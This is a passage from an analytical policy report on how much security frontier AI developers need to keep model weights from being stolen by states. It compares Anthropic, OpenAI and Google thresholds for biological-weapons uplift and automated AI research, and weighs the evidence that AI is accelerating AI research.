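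The critics also have a point about legitimacy, and Anthropic's own policy partly supports it. Anthropic says it worries about automated research partly because it could rapidly upset the global balance of power. A model that does this for its developer's government upsets the balance just as a stolen one would. The policy also calls for controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around, so Anthropic does not assume that the rightful owner is safe. Whether people elsewhere should welcome an American lead is a political question that cannot be settled by a capability test. The answer determines *D* in the formula, so a developer that includes a large *D* for a rival's progress is taking a political position.

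### States inside a shared safety regime

Anthropic's policy offers a way to decide which states a developer must defend against. It recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Under this recommendation, developers should match their security to the most capable attackers they can plausibly expect from outside any "credible industry-wide safety regime", but those inside the regime need not guard their weights against one another. The recommendation for novel chemical and biological weapons has a similar condition. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic once committed to SL4 and now recommends it to the whole industry, so the exemption is part of an ideal arrangement, not the company's current practice.

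The exemption follows from what the policy is meant to prevent. Anthropic asks for a strong argument that theft will not make anyone, including users backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Theft by a state that guarded the model well and used it carefully could pass that test, even if the developer lost its whole lead. In the formula, a good regime makes *p* small because members have to protect any dangerous weights they hold. It also reduces the part of *D* that comes from reckless use, and the rest of *D*, the lost lead, no longer counts.

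However, an "industry-wide" regime binds companies that develop AI, but not intelligence services. A country's companies could follow every rule while its spies stole weights and ran them in a secret facility that no inspector visited. The exemption would be safe only if the regime also bound the government and covered models it had not developed itself. A member caught stealing weights would also give the others good reason to doubt that it kept the remaining rules.

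Exempting one state does not necessarily reduce the level of protection a developer needs, because the strongest actor outside the regime sets that level. If the United States and China both joined but Russia and North Korea did not, American developers would still face OC4 operations. The exemption might save them the cost of SL5, but they would still need SL4.

A reckless small state such as North Korea is hard to fit into the distinction between the two purposes. It lacks the chips and industry to turn a stolen model into a lead over the United States, but it has capable hackers. RAND cites a 2015 press report that put its spending on cyber operations at 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million. The danger is that it would use the model for weapons or attacks, or sell it. This looks like misuse, except that the attacker is a state and SL3 may not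 stop it. Aschenbrenner points out that governments try hard to keep nuclear weapons from such countries even though the established nuclear powers would remain far ahead. A developer can therefore want defence against states even if it doesn't care who leads. Anthropic's wording handles this case correctly, because such a state is outside any credible regime.

Allied governments are a harder case. An ally's progress may not harm the developer's country, but allies do spy on each other. In the 1980s Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, sold secrets to Israel. An ally that steals the weights creates a second copy where the developer cannot inspect it, so *p* is not zero. Anthropic's wording does not exempt allies. It would count an ally that guards its models badly as a threat, but not a strategic rival that followed the rules, which is sensible for preventing catastrophe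 but odd if the aim is to preserve a lead. In practice, counting allies as threats rarely changes the decision about protection, because defences that stop a hostile service will also stop a friendly one of equal skill. The developer can also offer the ally supervised access, which removes much of the reason to steal.

If a rival already has an equal model, there is no lead left to deny. The rival has little reason to steal, though it may still want to sabotage. Misuse becomes a joint problem because terrorists can get the same capability from either country. Suppose each model independently has a 20 per cent chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks is 36 per cent. If one developer improves its security and cuts its own chance to 5 per cent, the joint chance falls only to 24 per cent. If both do so, it falls to about 10 per cent. Each side then gains more from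 the rival's better security than from further improvements to its own. This is a good argument for a shared regime and for exempting a rival that joins one.

The rival could leave the regime overnight, however, and a developer that had relied on the exemption would then be exposed for the years it takes to prepare the special buildings and chips for SL5. Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now without deciding whether to use them. This would insure the developer against the regime's collapse without requiring anyone to agree first on whether the rival's progress is a harm.

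## Help with biological and chemical weapons

A deliberately started pandemic would kill people whichever country led in AI, so there is reason to guard a model that might help start one whether or not a rival's progress is harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI each define two thresholds in this area. The lower covers helping people with basic training make a known weapon, and the higher covers the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. The case for defending against states depends mostly on the higher threshold.

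### The two thresholds

Anthropic's current definitions took effect in July 2026. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, new or existing, and use it to catastrophic effect. A model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic estimates that these experts number in the hundreds. To meet this threshold, the model must let a well-resourced team do all the work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of them. The novel weapon must also be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

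OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a High threshold and a Critical one. A model reaches High if it gives novices enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or use connected laboratory equipment to complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological agent with no human involved.

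| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help to people with basic training, up to and including use of the weapon | Meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat |
| Higher threshold | Replaces scarce experts for a well-resourced team | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or makes an agent without human involvement |
| Security at the lower threshold | Precautions against opportunistic theft (recommended to the whole industry) | OpenAI's "High" security controls |
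| Security at the higher threshold | Roughly SL4, depending on the likely attackers (recommended to the whole industry) | No standard yet; OpenAI would halt development until it had one |

The lower thresholds are similar, but the higher ones can classify the same model differently. A model that helps a leading virologist develop something previously out of reach, but is no use to a team without a virologist, would cross OpenAI's higher threshold but not Anthropic's. A model that could run an automated laboratory and make a regulated agent would also be Critical for OpenAI, even if the agent is already known. Anyone who owned the equipment could use such a model, however little they knew, so it would be dangerous if stolen by a much wider range of people than the word "expert" suggests.

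Anthropic has changed its higher threshold more than once. The March 2025 version covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. By February 2026, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the threshold covered moderately resourced actors in general, including teams backed by experts, and weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The current wording, introduced in May, sets a lower bar for damage but covers only one route to it, replacing scarce experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August edition, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers that route a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at no other. The change also removed states from the definition. They now matter only through the recommended level of security, which depends on who the strongest plausible attackers are.

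### Who would steal each capability

OpenAI says the danger at its lower threshold is terrorism by non-state actors, and Anthropic's February report similarly describes a threat from individuals or small groups with limited resources. A government with its own chemists would gain little from the basic help a model gives at this level, so the harm from the state's own use is close to zero. That harm is *D* in the formula for the harm that a state theft adds, *D* + *p* × *M*.

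The people who would gain most from a model's help may be unable to steal it, since someone who needs laboratory work explained probably couldn't also break into a leading AI company. More plausibly, a criminal gang would steal the weights for ransom or resale, and a violent buyer would end up with a copy. Anthropic's recommended precautions suit this threat because they target opportunists and include central control over software updates and other companies' applications. SL3 is meant to stop attackers of this kind.

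Onward transfer could still justify SL4 at the lower threshold, but perhaps not for long. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 protections, which it uses for models at this threshold, since May 2025. On Rescorla's estimate of the gap, open-weight models would have matched the first protected model by mid-2026, unless their developers had left dangerous biology out of the training data. A company that wants SL4 on these grounds should therefore show that no open-weight model provides the same help, and check again as new ones appear.

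The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns a funded team that lacks a particular kind of expert, and some non-state groups fit that description. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of money and several university-trained scientists in the early 1990s. Its attempted biological attacks failed, but it killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A CB-2 model would offer such a group the expertise it could not recruit. But groups like Aum are rare, and RAND puts even well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, so they do not justify SL4 on their own. Governments with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs are much more common, so the case for SL4 depends on whether a government would gain anything from stealing the model.

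### What a state would gain

One objection is that states can run weapons programmes without a model. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret one for nearly twenty years after signing the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the American intelligence agencies' assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and adds that frontier models could speed these programmes up. The assessment supports the objection as much as it answers it, because a state that already has a programme would gain speed from stealing a model rather than a new capability.

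The objection is largely right for the most scientifically advanced states. They have leading specialists, or can train them, so a model that replaces specialists gives them little. The objection is much less convincing for weaker states. If only a few hundred people in the world have the necessary skill, a government with money, buildings and loyal scientists may still be unable to recruit any of those few hundred. The states that matter most for this trigger are those whose hackers are better than their biologists. North Korea is the clearest candidate, because SL3 may not stop its hackers and the US State Department assesses that it has an offensive biological weapons programme.

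Even a strong state has some reason to want the model, because it could help keep a weapons programme secret. The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light partly because a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Each specialist a programme recruits might reveal it, and foreign intelligence services can watch the few people with the right skills. A model that does part of the specialists' work reduces both risks. If the state ran a stolen copy on its own machines, the developer would also have no record of its questions.

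A state might steal a model instead of opening an account under a false name because it wants secrecy, or because the public product may not offer the same help. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. These safeguards can fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, biological filters were missing for eleven months. When the safeguards work, they give a determined user more reason to steal the weights. A company that tightens its filters without improving its weight security may therefore replace some of the risk of misuse with a risk of theft.

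Governments seem to have less reason to use a novel weapon capable of causing a pandemic, since the disease would probably spread back to their own populations. A weak government might still want one as a threat of last resort. It could also lose control of the weapon. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. That outbreak stayed local because anthrax rarely passes from person to person, but an agent designed to spread would be harder to contain. Stealing a model that helps build such weapons can therefore add harm even if the state never intends to use them, because more weapons programmes mean more chances of an accident.

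At this level, a single misuse after onward transfer could do far more harm than at the lower threshold, so *M* is larger. But the chance that the weights reach someone who can use them, *p*, is smaller. A recipient would still need money, staff and a laboratory, which rules out most of the people who might get a leaked copy, and would also have to get past physical barriers such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

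Even a small increase in the probability of an attack can still justify the cost of protection. In the invented example from the earlier sections, SL4 costs an extra $500 million a year and prevents, on average, one state theft every two years. It pays for itself on those thefts alone if each would add at least $1 billion of expected harm. For an attack that causes $200 billion of damage, which is in the range OpenAI counts as severe, a theft adds that much if it raises the probability of the attack by one in 200. For a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, assuming roughly $10 trillion of damage, an increase of one in 10,000 is enough. SL5, which had to prevent $25 billion of harm per theft in the earlier example, would require an increase of one in 400 for the same pandemic.

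No trial could detect a change of one in 10,000. This makes the higher threshold a strong argument for security but also easy to abuse, because the same arithmetic would justify SL4 for a model that helped only very slightly. Keeping the trigger from applying to every model therefore requires evidence of how much models help people.

### Trials with novices

The best-designed study of novices is Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants attempted tasks in a real laboratory. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core set, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

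The percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, meaning the models hindered people, to 2.6 times. These results are stronger evidence against a dramatic effect from that summer's models than against a modest one. They do not establish how much help the far stronger models of late 2026 would give.

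AI has helped novices more in written tests than in the laboratory. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 per cent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 per cent. In the laboratory trial, almost everyone failed with or without AI. The gap between the two results suggests that practical skill was the main obstacle for novices in 2025. A company that treats high scores on written tests as proof that a model has crossed the lower threshold will tend to trigger protection too early.

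This evidence weakens the argument that help to novices justifies weight security beyond SL3. It weakens the case for SL3 itself less, because SL3 costs much less and protects against many other losses. It also has little bearing on trained people, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. Trained people are a concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. This doesn't prove that the scientists intended to build a weapon, since much legitimate research looks similar. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, records only one case that involved the company's most capable models, and that was a case of illicit distillation.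 Users like these scientists could therefore have gained more from stolen weights than from the models they were using.

### Judgements on the higher threshold

Anthropic's own assessments changed quickly in 2026. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors produce novel weapons. In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and again for Mythos 5.2 in November.

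The evidence on Mythos 5.2 comes largely from people with relevant training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and experts graded their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario.

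Mythos 5.2 saved a lot of time, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model tended to cite research that was only loosely relevant and to present small variations on existing work as new ideas. Much of a specialist's job is to notice such errors, which a team without one might miss. The low feasibility scores are good evidence that the model cannot yet replace a specialist.

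The method has weaknesses. Graders and participants estimated the time savings, which were not measured by comparing randomly assigned groups. The teams also had serious trouble with the tools and the product through which they used the model, so a thief who built better tools around the stolen weights might get more help from the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic relied mainly on tests with people and had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. Tests with people are more realistic, but they are slow and expensive, so a company can run only a few for each model.

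Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but asked what result would have persuaded Anthropic that it had. He also doubted that the method would warn of a sudden jump in ability. Lack of warning is a serious problem for a security trigger, because nobody can add SL4 in the weeks between a test and a release, and the weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends.

The verdict on CB-2 also matters less for theft than Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 without its safeguards, because a thief would have the model without them. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains for the November versions, so stealing either gives the thief both. A model can significantly help a well-funded team long before it can replace the team's missing expert. Mythos 5 would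 have been at or near the threshold as worded in March 2025, but it is below the threshold as now worded, so the recommendation of SL4 does not apply. If Anthropic is right about how much the model helps without safeguards, there has been a case for defending it against states with weak biology programmes since June 2026 at the latest.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

The gap between "significantly helps" and "replaces an expert" leaves a company with a lot of discretion. To conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, evaluators need evidence that it can support a whole project, from design to deployment. They cannot test this directly, since that would mean building the weapon. A single weak step is enough to conclude that the model has not crossed CB-2, so even honest evaluators will tend to place a model below the threshold.

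One remedy is to keep both thresholds and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on something a company can measure without building a weapon, such as how much time the model saves a trained team, how often experts have to correct its work, or how well it handles one difficult step in a harmless stand-in project. Before testing, the company would decide which results count as reaching each level and how it would respond. It would then have to take some action on partial evidence or explain why it did not.

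The results for Mythos 5.2 show how this might work for weight security. Suppose a company had promised to start preparing for SL4 once graders put the time saved at ten working days, and to have SL4 in force once any report scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility (both thresholds are invented). Opus 5.5, at 8.4 days, would not have reached the first threshold. Mythos 5.2, at 15 days, would have reached the first but not the second. The company would now be ordering hardware and vetting staff, but would not yet have imposed the full restrictions on its researchers.

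Anthropic already takes some precautions before a model reaches CB-2. When it launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, although it had judged the underlying model to be below that threshold. But these product filters don't stop anyone from stealing the model. A warning level would be more useful if it specified a security measure as well as a product safeguard.

The main argument against warning levels is that companies have tried something similar and given it up. Anthropic's early policy specified tests in advance and called for a safety margin, so that a model would trigger protection before it became dangerous. In October 2024 it dropped both requirements. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, that its best tests changed often, and that nobody could yet say how large the margin should be. A warning level based on working days saved would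 have the same defects. Graders' estimates might vary between rounds, and a model could save weeks of reading without helping with the step that holds a weapons project back.

These defects are a stronger reason to revise the measurements regularly, with outside experts and before each new model is tested, than to do without intermediate levels. Anthropic's current policy suggests that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated AI research, and the same reasoning applies to biology. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If the first level only starts preparations, a false alarm wastes some planning and early orders for equipment, so fairly weak evidence can justify triggering it. Putting SL4 fully into force slows research for as long as it lasts, so a company can reasonably ask for stronger evidence first.

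## Automation of AI research

A model that can do AI research may create more kinds of danger than one that can only help with pathogens, because whoever holds it can use it to build stronger models, which may have biological, cyber and military capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL4 only for AI research ability, and a level slightly above SL2 for biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

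### What counts as automated research

A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can also meet the threshold. Anthropic would compare the new pace both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

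OpenAI and Google each have an earlier and a later threshold.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of progress | Roughly SL4, recommended to the whole industry |
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's "High" controls |
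| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation's improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | No standard yet; OpenAI would halt development until it had one |
| Google, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically | SL3 |
| Google, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |

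The cost tests are a better guide to a model's value to a company than to a state that might steal it. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year. A model that did the same work for $5 million would pass Anthropic's test, and one that needed $10 million would fail. But a government with plenty of chips and few experienced researchers might be willing to pay $10 million. A model that replaced 19 of every 20 researchers would also fail, because Anthropic would still need the twentieth, but a state would have strong reason to steal it.

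### What a faster pace means

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate far more than doubles a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer's computing power and the efficiency of its methods each triple every year, which together have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

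OpenAI's later threshold requires five times the 2024 rate of progress. Its example is completing the step from its reasoning model o1 to a successor, o3, in four weeks. Three months at that rate would bring fifteen months of ordinary progress, or about a 16-fold gain in Anthropic's example. A full year would bring five years of ordinary progress, or about a 59,000-fold gain (9^5). OpenAI's most serious threshold is therefore much further away than Anthropic's, at least when both measure the pace of progress.

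Doubling the overall pace requires efficiency gains to more than double in pace, because automating AI research does not speed up the construction of data centres. If computing power still only triples each year, efficiency has to improve 27-fold for the overall gain to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, efficiency gains must come three times as fast as before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, alongside the threefold gain from better methods. On those figures, efficiency gains would have to come about three and a half times as fast.

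### Why a state gains most

Google warns that someone with enough computing power and unrestricted access to a model that automates research could quickly reach capabilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. Anthropic likewise expects that faster AI research alone could bring rapid advances in weapons, robotics and energy. A developer that guards such a model therefore does not need to predict which dangerous capability will come next.

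A criminal gang lacks the computing power to exploit such a model, but a state or a company it backs could use it to run large experiments and train a successor, so the harm from the state's own use (*D* in the earlier formula) is large. SL3 would keep out attackers such as criminal gangs, which have the least use for the model.

The successors are also dangerous because the thief would train them outside the original developer's control, possibly in a hurry and with little testing, and each one could itself leak.

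The argument for protection against state attackers is weaker for a model that only speeds up research, because much of the benefit then depends on things a thief wouldn't get with the weights, such as the company's tools, its records of past experiments and staff who know how to use them. Google recommends SL3 rather than SL4 at its acceleration threshold partly because it expects the speed-up to come from models integrated into how a company works. Companies measure how much a model speeds up their own research, but decisions about guarding against theft depend on how much it would help whoever stole it.

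### A nine-month lead, before and after a theft

Suppose a developer has just built the first model that automates AI research, and that such a model doubles the pace of progress for whoever has it. A rival state has one fifth of the developer's computing power and would need nine months to build an equal model on its own. These numbers are illustrative, although nine months is within Rescorla's estimate of the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

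If the state steals the weights today and can use them at once, the lead falls from nine months to zero. The developer then pulls ahead again because it can run more experiments and larger training runs. Let *s* be the thief's pace as a fraction of the developer's. A model that the developer finishes *m* months after the theft takes the thief *m*/*s* months, so the thief's delay is:

**Lag = m × (1/s − 1)**

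The doubling cancels out because both sides benefit from it. *s* depends on how strongly computing power affects progress, which nobody knows precisely. The table shows three possibilities.

| How pace varies with computing power | Thief's pace (*s*) | When the thief matches the developer's six-month model | The same without the theft | When the developer regains a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
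| In proportion | 20% | Month 30 | Month 39 | Month 2.3 |
| With its square root | 45% | Month 13.4 | Month 22.4 | Month 7.3 |
| With its fourth root | 67% | Month 9 | Month 18 | Month 18.2 |

In the middle row, the developer needs a little over seven months to finish a model that the thief will take nine months longer to match. The gap reopens in every row, and fastest where computing power matters most. But the theft also brings each of the thief's later models forward by nine months, and the developer's later successes don't reverse that. Those nine months matter if the goal is to delay dangerous capabilities, while keeping the developer ahead depends on how soon the gap reopens.

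Automation increases the progress made each month. In Anthropic's example, nine months bring a gain of about fivefold at the ordinary rate and 27-fold at the doubled rate. At the doubled rate, a nine-month lag would leave the thief much further behind in capability than the same lag does today.

The example assumes that the thief can use the model immediately and steals only once. If the thief needed three months to build tools around the model, the theft would save it six months instead of nine. But a state that can break in once may do so again. In the middle row, a state that stole the newest model every six months would never be more than 3.3 months behind.

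In the earlier invented example, SL5 broke even at $25 billion of added harm per theft. If the nine months were the only harm, each month would have to cause about $2.8 billion of harm to justify the cost. Whether a month causes that much depends largely on whether a rival's progress is a harm, which is a political question.

### Computing power as a limit

AI research depends on experiments that run on chips. If chips are the main limit, a developer with ten times as many researchers, human or artificial, may have most of them waiting for results. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, adds that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so doubling progress requires far more than double the research work. He compares this to the wartime physicists at Los Alamos, who would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time by thinking twice as fast.

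A "tenfold speed-up" in AI research can mean very different things depending on whether it refers to labour or to progress. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power of 0.3, while the number of chips stays the same. Ten times the labour would then double the pace, since 10^0.3 is about 2. With a power of 0.5, the pace would slightly more than triple. Both powers are invented for illustration.

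Despite this objection, there is still a case for defending against states, because the states that would steal such a model have more chips than anyone else outside the leading companies. But the objection does mean that a theft matters less if the thief is short of chips, which American export controls are meant to ensure. A better researcher can also get more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability directly.

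Jaffe and Sherburn split each research project between two AI models to measure judgement separately from programming skill. The model under test described experiments in words and interpreted the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported back. The researchers set eight tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile requests, and allowed up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

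The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), at about one thirtieth of their cost. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of the chip time used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no similar acceleration.

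The 2.3 figure measures time saved on the same hardware, so it does not prove that a thief could manage with fewer than half the chips. The tasks also gave quick, checkable feedback and told the model which problem to solve. Choosing the problem may be harder, and a large training run can take months to show whether an idea was good. Still, the result weakens the view that a country short of chips would have little use for an automated researcher, since such a country would need to learn as much as possible from each experiment.

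### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model does not improve when its developer releases a better one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. At that rate, a model nine months behind the newest one can handle tasks only about one sixth as long.

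AI models become outdated, which is a good reason not to spend heavily on protecting an ordinary one. This reason is weaker for a model that can do AI research, because a thief with enough chips can use it to train a replacement. That is the most important use of the stolen weights, and the thief will still have the replacement when those weights are out of date.

A thief would also need people to do the work that the model does badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from METR's November tests that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A state with few good AI researchers would therefore gain less from today's models than a company such as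 OpenAI does. China has plenty of good AI researchers, so this is little protection against the state that worries American developers most.

### Research ideas and weights

A rival can also catch up by learning how a developer trains its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", which include network design, training methods, and techniques for running a finished model efficiently. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method doesn't give the thief a model that works immediately, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterward. For example, someone who stole the technique of training models on human ratings before its inventors published it could have made each of their own later models much more useful.

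Ideas are much harder to guard than weights. Some of the most valuable, including the attention mechanism that modern language models depend on, can be explained in a conversation. The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to obtain such secrets. The experts rated using human sources as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Protection against capable states would involve shielded buildings, government-style vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication, and dividing staff into small groups that do not share their work. According to the report, this would slow work more than weight security does, because it affects what everyone says and writes rather than one set of files.

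If a spy can learn the important methods in conversation, securing only the weights may preserve little of a developer's lead, even at SL5. Guarding the weights is still worthwhile, because a rival that has only the ideas must train the model itself. A rival with one fifth of the developer's chips would need ten months for a training run that takes the developer two. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so the researchers treat adequate weight security as a requirement for protecting ideas. They accept that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and a lower level for its ideas.

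A model that discovers new methods holds some of the ability that used to exist only in researchers' heads, which makes its weights more valuable compared with any one idea. Automated research could also make ideas easier to keep secret, since fewer people may need to know each discovery, but the ideas would all be in the AI systems' logs, where a thief could copy them. Some ideas lose their value within weeks because something better replaces them or a rival finds them too. If automation speeds up discovery everywhere, stolen ideas may go out of date sooner, while the means of producing new ones stays valuable.

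### Whether a model has crossed the threshold

Evidence from 2026 suggests that Anthropic is close to its threshold and may have passed it. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude had to choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research projects. Its score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output if the quality of the code stayed the same. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a weak point because models may write longer code than people do for the same job.

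In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it considered a speedup above two plausible but thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

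Tests of individual models are no longer enough to determine whether AI can automate AI research. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. It now has to rely more on how fast the whole company is progressing. Google also plans to use its own progress as evidence, because it does not expect anyone else to try harder than it does to get its models to do research.

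In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Narayanan, a computer scientist, pointed out that the highest level of automation on the company's chart was still at zero. He argues that handing over tasks need not speed up progress, because between those tasks people still do work that nobody can specify well enough to delegate. As a precedent, he notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but deliver only moderately faster.

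METR's later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), partly answers Narayanan's objection by measuring progress itself. It drew on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR compared how fast scores on a combined index of AI benchmarks rose before and after October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

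The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The benchmarks mostly have clear right answers, so they may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

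In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that the threshold has been crossed. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The wording of the policy favours Cotra's conclusion, because it requires a doubling of overall progress but only a plausible case that automation caused much of it. The 20 per cent that METR attributed to other causes therefore does not rule out her conclusion. AI may also have sped up some of the work before October 2025, in which case the comparison understates the change. The public evidence best supports the view that Anthropic is at the threshold, within measurement error.

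The strongest models involved were not publicly available. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI repeatedly improving itself.) The acceleration is much clearer when internal models are included. A security rule that applied only at release would therefore not protect the weights that a state would most want to steal.

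If Anthropic has crossed the threshold, then by its own recommendation to the industry it should be at SL4. Security reviews reported in December put it at or just below SL3. In its plan for itself, Anthropic commits to completing ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers and to keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development work, but not to reaching SL4 by any date.

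### SL4 or SL5

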